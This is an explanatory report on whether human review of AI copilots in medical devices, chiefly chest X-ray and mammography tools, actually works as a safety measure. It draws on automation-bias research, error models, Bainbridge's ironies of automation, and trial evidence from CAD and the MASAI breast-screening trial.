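# Human-in-the-loop AI copilots in medical devices: do they work as a safety and oversight principle?

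## What is an AI copilot in medical devices, and who checks it?

An AI copilot is software that drafts a text, flags a finding or recommends a step, while a person makes the decision. Copilot design means any arrangement that divides the work this way. The name comes from aviation. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz (2023) explain that a co-pilot works under direction and can take over tasks when needed, but the pilot makes the critical decisions and carries the final responsibility. They caution that putting a human in charge makes clear who is accountable but does not necessarily improve outcomes, because a machine may do some diagnostic tasks more accurately than the person overseeing it.

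In medical devices, this arrangement occurs at two stages. Engineers use AI to draft documents and code while designing a device, and review the drafts. Clinicians then use finished devices that contain AI, and review the output.

### Devices and decision support

Regulators treat a product as an AI medical device when its AI serves a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, applies much the same test in its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. Under that test, an AI tool that helps an engineer write a specification is not a medical device, because it has no medical purpose of its own.

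Most of these products analyse medical images. Radiology tools made up nearly 80% of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised AI devices, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, and MedTech Dive reported 331 in 2025 alone, the most in any year. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, which produces text or images.

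Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. Under US law, it does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these criteria, and the training provider CITI Program explains them in plain language. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as patient data or guidelines, support a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline and displays the relevant passage may therefore be exempt from device regulation, but one that reads X-rays is not, because it analyses images, however carefully a doctor checks it.

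### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when a person monitors the system or audits a sample of its outputs and can intervene, but does not approve each one. People use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by comparing the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. In practice, the person is in the loop if an output has no effect until they act, and on the loop if it takes effect anyway.

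This settles some cases that look ambiguous. Someone whose signature is required is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. A person who has thirty seconds to veto an automatic action is on the loop, even though they may be watching just as closely. An auditor who reviews last week's outputs is also on the loop, but the audit can change only how the system behaves from then on and comes too late for the patients already affected.

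The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. A radiologist who must sign every report is in the loop for the reports, but if the software also reorders her queue without her approval, she is at most on the loop for deciding which patients wait.

Neither phrase describes how well the person checks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even when a person is formally assigned to oversee it. Baum and Laux likewise argue that being in the right position isn't enough, because the person also needs the information, ability and authority to act. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains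 how the EU's AI Act calls on manufacturers to design for this.

### One chest X-ray reader, checked twice

Suppose a company is building a chest X-ray reader, a program that marks X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. The company needs requirements that state what the program must do, a list of hazards that could harm a patient, the code, and test cases that show whether the code meets the requirements. Engineers ask a large language model to draft all four.

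Much of this already happens in the industry. Burk, in *Why Gen AI is a Win for MedTech*, describes development teams that use AI to turn interview transcripts into statements of user needs, to turn a plain description of a system into design documents, and to write code and test cases. He says every output should count as a draft until a qualified engineer has reviewed, verified and approved it. He also argues that device makers already have the processes for this, because IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires formal reviews at each stage. Burk directs software engineering at a firm that does this work for clients, and he gives no figures on how many drafting errors the reviewers catch. He concedes that where a company has no policy on AI, engineers tend to use consumer tools quietly, and some of the content then skips review.

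Burk warns that an error in an early document can work its way through everything that follows. Suppose the language model drafts a requirement that the program shall analyse chest X-rays of adults who are standing up. Hospitals also X-ray very sick patients lying in bed, and a collapsed lung looks different on those films. The model builds the hazard list from the requirement, so the list has no entry for bedside films. It builds the test cases from the requirement too, so every test film shows a standing patient, and the program passes every test. An engineer who compares the tests with the requirements will find that they agree, and only someone who knows how a ward takes X-rays is likely to notice that bedside films are missing.

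The company then sells the program to a hospital. A radiologist opens a film, sees whether the program has marked anything, looks at the image herself and writes the report. One night she opens a film taken of a patient in bed. The program marks nothing, and the screen doesn't show that the engineers never tested it on films like this. She is now the last person who can correct for that omission, which was made early in the design.

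So the two reviews depend on each other, but they are very different jobs. The engineer reviews a document a few times, with colleagues to help and several days to do it, and any error the engineer misses goes into every copy of the product. The radiologist checks one output after another all day, and what she misses harms one patient at a time. They also check different kinds of AI. In this example, the engineer reads fluent text from a language model, while the radiologist looks at a mark on an image. We can therefore infer little about whether engineers catch errors from evidence that radiologists do, or vice versa.

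### Automation bias

Both reviewers are at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Psychologists call following wrong advice a commission error and missing something the system did not flag an omission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which includes this distinction. If the X-ray program marks a skin fold and the radiologist reports a collapsed lung, she makes a commission error. If it marks nothing and she overlooks a real collapse that she would have seen unaided, she makes an omission error. The engineer makes the equivalent mistakes by approving a plausible but false entry in the hazard list or by not noticing that the list lacks bedside films.

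*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment that predates today's AI, gives a sense of how large the effect can be. Participants prescribed both with software whose alerts were sometimes right and sometimes wrong and, as a control, with no alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did in the control condition. Whether the software helps on balance therefore depends on how often it is right.

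### Counting what a test finds

Researchers use two numbers to describe how often a test is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung (these figures, like the program, are invented). The program flags 45 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 855 of the 950 patients without a collapsed lung, so its specificity is also 90%. Although the two rates are equal, the radiologist is left with two different tasks. She must reject the false alarms, which make up about two in three of the 140 flagged films. She must also find the 5 collapsed lungs among the 860 unflagged films, or roughly one in every 170 films that the program has in effect classed as normal.

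People do this kind of searching badly. Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour while watching for rare visual events. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, and that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. A better program can make this worse in one respect, because the missed collapses she is looking for become rarer.

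### Ways of dividing the work

The hospital can arrange the same program and the same radiologist in several ways. The common patterns are these:

- AI first: the radiologist sees the program's marks as soon as she opens the film.
- Human first: she records her own reading, then sees the marks and may revise it.
- AI as second reader: she and the program read each film separately, and a further reader or a fixed rule settles any disagreement.
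- AI as triage: the program sorts the queue so that suspicious films reach her sooner.
- Alert only on a suspected error: the program compares her reading with its own and stays silent unless they conflict.

The patterns differ most in whether the radiologist forms her own view before the software can influence it. Baum and Laux point out that two people can hold the same position in a process while one judges independently and the other judges through the machine, and that a person's value as a check often depends on this. In the AI-first pattern, nobody can tell afterwards what she would have seen unaided. In the alert-only pattern, the software checks the person's work, much as a spelling checker does. Sellen and Horvitz recommend considering when this makes more sense than having the person check the software. In triage, the radiologist still reads every film if the program only changes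 the order of the queue. If the hospital also lets the program clear normal-looking films by itself, she is no longer in the loop for those patients.

### Four meanings of "works"

Asking whether the copilot works can mean asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same device. As an example using the invented patients, suppose the hospital measures the performance of the radiologist alone, the program alone, and the two together with the AI-first pattern.

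| Who reads the 1,000 films | Collapsed lungs found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 40 | 30 |
| Program alone | 45 | 95 |
| Radiologist with program | 44 | 20 |

Here the person and program together clearly do better than the person alone, finding four more collapsed lungs and raising ten fewer false alarms. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program for its existing staff mostly needs this comparison.

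Compared with the AI alone, the pair found one fewer collapsed lung but raised 75 fewer false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how a hospital weighs a missed collapse against needless scans and treatment. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, and this pair did not achieve it on sensitivity. The EDPS lists the belief that such combinations work better as a flawed assumption about human oversight, because people may over-rely on the AI or hesitate to override it when it is wrong.

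A third question is whether the person catches the AI's errors, which the totals in the table don't show. Suppose the radiologist rejected 77 of the program's 95 false flags but found only 1 of the 5 collapsed lungs it missed, and would have found 3 of those 5 had she read the films unaided. Then two patients went undiagnosed because she used the program, even though the pair did better overall than she would have done alone. Had she still found those two, the pair's total would have been 46, which is also better than the program's. This question matters most to anyone who relies on the human as a safety measure, and it can't be answered from a trial that reports only overall accuracy.

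Regulators have begun to ask for evidence on how the human and the AI perform together. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) calls on manufacturers to assess the performance of "the human-AI team, rather than just the device in isolation". The principle does not specify what the team should be compared with, so a manufacturer could follow it and still answer only the easiest of these questions.

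The last question is whether the person can still do all this after long use. A radiologist who has read with the program for three years may check its marks less carefully than she did in the trial. She may also have lost some of her unaided ability (deskilling), and find 36 collapsed lungs on her own where she once found 40. The IMDRF draft names both dangers, as "verification fatigue" and the "de-learning of clinical knowledge", and cautions that such risks may develop over time and escape detection in testing or early use. A study that lasts a few weeks, with readers who trained before the software arrived, is unlikely to detect them.

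## Why keep a human in charge?

*Clinical AI in Radiology* sets out the usual case for human review, in which qualified professionals correct an AI's outputs before they affect care and the radiologist remains responsible for the final reading. Five arguments support this approach. A second check catches different errors, clinicians know things about the patient that the data leave out, and people notice when a case is unlike anything in the AI's training data. Treatment choices also depend on values, and someone has to be accountable for the result.

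If the arguments about checking, context and unusual cases are right, fewer errors will reach patients when a human is in charge, so evidence can count against those arguments. The arguments about values and accountability could justify leaving the decision to a person even if she never caught an error.

### Two checks and the errors they share

Suppose the chest X-ray program misses 10% of collapsed lungs, and the radiologist, reading alone, also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of collapsed lungs (10% × 10%). If they miss the same ones, that figure is 10%, and the second check catches no additional cases.

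Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general formula while studying an early tool that marked suspicious features on mammograms:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when films that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the human, zero when the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative when films that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

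Errors can overlap even if the radiologist never sees the program's output. Suppose nine in ten collapses are plain and the radiologist and program each miss 5% of those, while one in ten is faint and each misses 55%. Each misses 10% overall. Both would miss 0.25% of the plain collapses and about 30% of the faint ones, or 3.25% of all collapses. That is over three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. A tool that finds the cancers readers find hardest could therefore be very useful even if it did much worse on most others, as Strigini and colleagues point out. Only measurement can show how far the errors of today's clinicians and AI systems overlap.

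The 1% figure is also based on the assumption that the pair finds a collapse whenever either of them notices it. But when the program marks a film, the radiologist must still decide whether the mark means disease. If she dismisses a correct mark as a skin fold, the patient goes untreated. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that readers would look at each film properly before turning to the marks. They therefore built a second model, in which the reader's chance of missing a cancer depends on whether the machine has marked it.

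They illustrated it with invented but realistic values, with which reader and machine together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the machine ten times less likely to miss the easy cancers lowers that only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those without help. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. With these values, even a machine that marked every cancer would leave 16.6% undiagnosed, because readers would still wrongly clear some patients whose films it had marked.

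### When review adds errors

A similar calculation shows when a reviewer helps. Let e be the AI's error rate, a the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong output, and h the chance that she overturns a right one. Then:

Residual error = e·a + (1 − e)·h

The first term counts the AI's errors that get past her, and the second counts the errors she introduces. Take a = 60% and h = 1%. The value for a is not far-fetched: in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong, on questions where the AI had low confidence. For 10,000 cases, the model gives these results:

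| AI's error rate | AI errors before review | AI errors she accepts | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 395 (3.95%) |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 (1.59%) |

A reviewer who behaves the same way with both AIs improves the weaker one's results but worsens the better one's. The break-even point is an AI error rate of h / (1 − a + h), or about 2.4% here.

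More vigilance doesn't necessarily lower the error rate in the second case. A reviewer who accepts 20% of wrong outputs and overturns 1% of right ones leaves an error rate of 1.19%, compared with 1% for the AI alone. A reviewer who accepts 60% of wrong outputs but overturns only 0.1% of right ones lowers the rate to 0.70%. When an AI is already accurate, unnecessary corrections can add more errors than review removes, and telling clinicians to be more suspicious could lead to more of these corrections.

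The model's result depends on three assumptions. The first is that there are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one. With more than two, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. In the same experiment, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

It also treats all errors as equally severe. At the 1% error rate, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 99. If the 40 are collapses the program missed and the 99 are false alarms she added, a hospital that considers a missed collapse ten times worse than a false alarm should keep her. If the 99 are real collapses that the program flagged and she dismissed, she does much more harm than you would expect from counting errors.

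Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer's behaviour stays the same as the AI improves. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may relax their checks on a reliable system, in which case a would rise as e falls. Strigini and colleagues shared this concern, but noted that cancers are so rare in screening that readers may see too few machine failures to notice an improvement. Realistic values of a have to come from experiments with clinicians.

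### Context that the data leave out

A reviewer is more useful if she has information that the AI lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether emergency physicians have such information. The study looked at patients with bleeding in the gut, for whom hospitals can calculate a standard risk score from nine inputs, such as whether the patient has liver disease. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups so that everyone in a group had identical inputs. No formula that uses only those inputs can tell the patients in a group apart.

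Within the groups, the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge carried some information about which patients would come to harm. The physicians must have been using something the score did not include, perhaps what they saw when they examined the patient.

This is good evidence that clinicians have useful context, but weaker evidence that they should have the final say. The researchers found that algorithmic risk scores were highly competitive with physicians' judgments. They also note that, since the 1950s, studies have often found that even simple formulas outperform experts. Most of the groups contained only a handful of patients, so the comparison could not show which patients would benefit most from a physician's opinion. Alur and colleagues propose using the physician's judgment only where it improves on the algorithm's prediction. The physician would then contribute information,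 but a rule might determine the final decision.

How much context a reviewer has also depends on her job. A doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is struggling to breathe, while a radiologist in another building may have only the film and a one-line referral. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, observes that much of the governance of medical AI falls to the individual provider, who "presumably knows the patient" and the health system. Providers in a busy hospital may not have that knowledge.

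### Cases unlike the training data

AI systems often give a confident answer to a case that should have raised doubts. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from the diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors identify partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. A model may put the chance that a borderline cell is a plasma cell at 52%, but the software reports only "plasma cell". A model can also do well on typical cells but fail on rare variants that are most common in aggressive disease, without noticeably lowering its average score. A specialist who recognises those variants could catch the error.

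However, Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people using decision support mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice least when it would help them most. He recommends that decision makers who recognise this limitation commit in advance to defer to the AI.

That advice is sound only if the AI does well on the cases people misjudge. If the AI was never trained on X-rays taken in bed, a radiologist who had promised to defer to it would have to accept any mistake it made on one. Himmelreich's argument therefore weakens the claim that people can tell when they need help, but it doesn't show that the AI is reliable on unfamiliar cases.

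Some failures are also invisible in any single case. An AI's accuracy may slip when a hospital changes its equipment or starts treating a different population, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, lists this kind of drift among the things a clinician cannot detect independently. Explanations from the software do not always help either. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study using written cases, in which a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully correct this.

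Gitau suggests having the model refer low-confidence cases to an expert instead of classifying them. The expert then doesn't have to notice that a case is unusual. But this requires realistic estimates of the model's confidence, and Gitau reports that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

### Values and accountability

Of two patients with the same small lung collapse, one may reasonably choose to have a drain inserted and the other to wait and see whether the lung recovers. A more accurate AI would not settle that choice for them. In *To err is human*, Rattan argues that AI cannot fully understand a patient's values, preferences and context, and that clinicians cannot delegate consent or conversations about uncertain outcomes to an algorithm. Rattan is dental director at Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints.

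This is a good reason for a clinician and patient to choose the treatment together, but a much weaker reason for a radiologist to check every mark on every film, since whether the lung has collapsed is a question of fact. Values also matter earlier, when a manufacturer decides how suspicious a film must look before the program flags it. With a lower threshold, the program finds more collapses but raises more false alarms. Gitau notes that the right balance for screening may be wrong for confirming a suspicion, but a clinician who sees only whether there is a mark cannot adjust that balance.

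Patients seem to want a person involved. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. Hospitals have reason to respect that preference, but it doesn't show whether the endoscopist catches errors.

One reason to keep a human in charge is that software can't be held accountable, so *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* leaves clinical responsibility with the treating clinician. But manufacturers and hospitals can also be held accountable, so the last person to see an output shouldn't necessarily carry all the blame.

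*Humans in the Loop* (2023), a Vanderbilt Law Review article, examines the laws that require or encourage human involvement. According to an online summary, the roles it identifies include protecting the dignity of the person affected and slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. A human may also serve as a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the system's creators, or as a token that shows something has been done.

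The radiologist who reads the bedside film could easily take the blame in this way. She signs the report, but the omission was in a requirements document she never saw. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures in such arrangements are often outside the human's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. Whether she would be legally liable is a separate question, but holding someone accountable improves safety only if that person can do something about the error.

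### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, raised doubts about human supervision long before medical AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where an automatic system ran the process and an operator watched for trouble. Bainbridge observed that designers who considered operators unreliable tried to remove them, but left them the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate. Operators then had to do the hardest parts of the job without the routine work that had given them practice.

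Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in how a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow each decision and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If the company automated because human judgment was inadequate, it is also unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.

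She also described how operators lose the ability to take over. Those who had once run a plant by hand could draw on that experience, but later generations might not have it. Manual operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for that. Making operators keep a log didn't guarantee that they paid attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same is presumably true of signing a report. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

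Not all of this applies to medicine. A radiologist who opens every film gets more practice than an operator waiting for an alarm, and she usually has more time to think. The concerns about inattention and lost skill apply most directly when a person is on the loop, or when the AI clears normal films without her. But even a radiologist who opens every film has difficulty checking a program that performs better than she does. If a hospital buys a program because it finds collapses that radiologists miss, it can't count on those radiologists to recognise when the program is right about those films.

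Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they were not short of time, and she did not argue for removing them. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned such concerns into a framework for designers. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their model distinguishes four functions that can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They recommend that designers judge a proposed division of work between person and machine by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills.

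In these terms, the chest X-ray program automates much of the analysis and leaves the choice of action to the radiologist. If it also reorders her queue, it selects and carries out that action without her. Saying that a human is "in charge" of such a system doesn't specify which functions she controls.

### The critiques in The BMJ and The Lancet

Two articles published in 2026 argue against relying on clinicians to oversee AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in The BMJ, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and potentially harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify not taking a biopsy, and they risk liability if the AI is right.

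The example shows that a clinician may have reasons to accept an output she believes is wrong. In the residual-error model, having to justify an override would raise *a* no matter how alert the clinician was, at least for false alarms. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the arrangement shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. They write that it depends on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably find and correct the errors of complex systems.

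*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026, The Lancet) argues that human oversight serves more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning AI outputs properly. It adds that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, oversight that assumes someone is always available is unrealistic and may increase risk.

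Their other reasons concern inequality. They argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that oversight built around a single, neutral reviewer fails to detect harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. Suppose an AI slightly underestimates how ill the patients in one group are. Each output may look plausible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients. Even a perfectly attentive clinician could miss it, so giving her more time would not solve the problem.

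Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating the AI's output as one opinion among several in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Neither article is a trial comparing reviewed with unreviewed AI, and "symbolic" may be too strong. A reviewer who accepts 60% of wrong outputs still rejects 40%, which is useful if she rarely overturns correct ones. The critiques are more convincing as arguments against treating her as the final guarantee of safety. A manufacturer that assumes she will catch nearly everything may do too little to prevent errors.

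### How defenders reply

Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in npj Digital Medicine by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who agree that involving a clinician is not enough. Like Baum and Laux, they want the clinician to have knowledge of the system, authority and a practical ability to intervene. They also want the clinician to have time to assess the outputs. They argue that hospitals should build in these conditions at every stage, from buying a product to retiring it, instead of depending on individual vigilance.

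In the thyroid example, this would mean the endocrinologist knows how often the tool mistakes cysts for cancer, has time to look again, and can reject the flag without disproportionate paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that clinicians lack the means to oversee AI, provided hospitals pay for these conditions. It does less to address harms that no individual case reveals, unless the monitoring also compares results across groups of patients.

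Gitau also considers the principles of human oversight sound, but thinks automation bias threatens them in practice. He recommends showing the AI's confidence, requiring documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the record, making disagreement easy and auditing errors. He also recommends that hospitals maintain their pathologists' expertise as the AI takes on more of the work. Making disagreement easier should help clinicians reject wrong outputs, but it may also lead them to reject more correct ones, so a hospital would need to measure both.

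Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can hide several different causes of error, and that the usual responses, training and changes in procedure, do not address them all.

Rattan argues that humans should oversee AI because it is still fragile, opaque and vulnerable to bias in its training data. He accepts that this may change, and that clinicians could then introduce errors into an otherwise reliable system. In the residual-error model, this turning point comes at 2.4% with the values used earlier. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites studies in which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning. It cautions that such tests do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI.

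Some people in the industry want to rely less on clinicians reviewing each output. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* calls the reviewing clinician a "crutch" that manufacturers use to pass risk on to users. It recommends that manufacturers with enough evidence claim that clinicians can "rely" on an output without having to review it. It also describes a product that reports normal chest X-rays on its own while a person regularly audits a sample. Hardian has a commercial interest in this change, because it is a consultancy for device makers and the company behind that product is its client. It accepts that manufacturers would need to provide more evidence, because they could no longer depend on a clinician to correct each output.

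## Does AI support reduce missed disease in medical images?

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have studied AI in hundreds of thousands of women. Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms and recall women for further tests if their X-rays (mammograms) look suspicious. Only about 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. In the Swedish and German programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, so AI support there has to be compared with two readers rather than one.

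Radiologists rarely find out whether they were right to clear a scan, so breast-screening researchers follow the women and count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a small 2026 study of three-dimensional mammography, radiologists re-examined the scans that preceded 46 interval cancers and judged 41% of the scans truly negative, even though they now knew about the cancer. Some interval cancers will therefore remain however well people or machines read the scans.

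### The warning from computer-aided detection

Long before today's AI, radiologists read mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD), copilot software that marks suspicious spots on the image and leaves the radiologist to judge them. The FDA approved it for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how quickly it spread after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying more for it in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in Medicare patients by 2008. By 2015, CAD cost the US over $400 million a year.

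Early support for computer-aided detection (CAD) came from laboratory studies, which measured how often the software marked known cancers on selected films. Fenton and colleagues (2007) instead studied ordinary practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), radiologists using CAD recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had biopsies, with no clear gain in early detection. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at the facilities that adopted CAD. The problem was largely the number of false marks radiologists had to consider, about 2,000 for each real cancer the software marked.

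Those early results might not apply once radiologists had learned to use CAD and facilities had switched from film to digital. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four in five of them read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity was almost identical (91.6% and 91.4%), and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result.

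More worryingly, among 107 radiologists in the same study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have preferred to use CAD on difficult scans. But they also cite an earlier experiment that found omission errors, with readers less likely to report certain visible lesions when the software had not marked them.

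Having a radiologist make the final decision on each of these mammograms did not make the CAD software useful. Its failure is a good reason to trust results from working screening programmes more than results on selected films. It doesn't mean that today's AI will fail too, because the technology is different.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest such result comes from the Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. They excluded 19 from the analysis.

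In the AI arm, software gave each scan a risk score. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. A human stayed in the loop because at least one radiologist read every scan, but the AI's score determined whether a second one did.

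*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader, which works out to roughly 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. This is consistent with the 44% reduction in reading workload reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). The table combines them with detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

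| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why "non-inferior" does not mean a 12% reduction

Lund University correctly reported 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 compared with 93), but this difference doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

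The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading by two radiologists, which is sensible for a method that nearly halves the work. The researchers set the non-inferiority margin at 20% in advance, meaning they would accept an interval cancer rate up to 1.20 times the rate in the control arm. The rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, so the AI arm passed narrowly. The trial did not demonstrate a reduction, because that would have required the whole interval to fall below 1.

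The results are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For every 100,000 women screened, that range is equivalent to between 70 fewer interval cancers and 28 more.

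The range is wide because interval cancers are rare. The trial included more than 100,000 women but only 175 interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 cancers between the arms (the square root of 175). The actual difference was 11. By a rough calculation, if AI support reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, supports AI-assisted reading but describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant.

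The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), fewer that were large or advanced (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the subtypes that tend to be aggressive (43 compared with 59). These would be the most valuable cancers to prevent, but Gommers and colleagues report the counts only descriptively, and they are even smaller than those for the main result.

### What higher sensitivity is worth

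The evidence that sensitivity improved is better. The gap between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and specificity did not suffer. But sensitivity in a screening trial has a peculiarity, which is easiest to see from how researchers calculate it:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI support, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI support had found the same 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but prevented no interval cancers, leaving their rate at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

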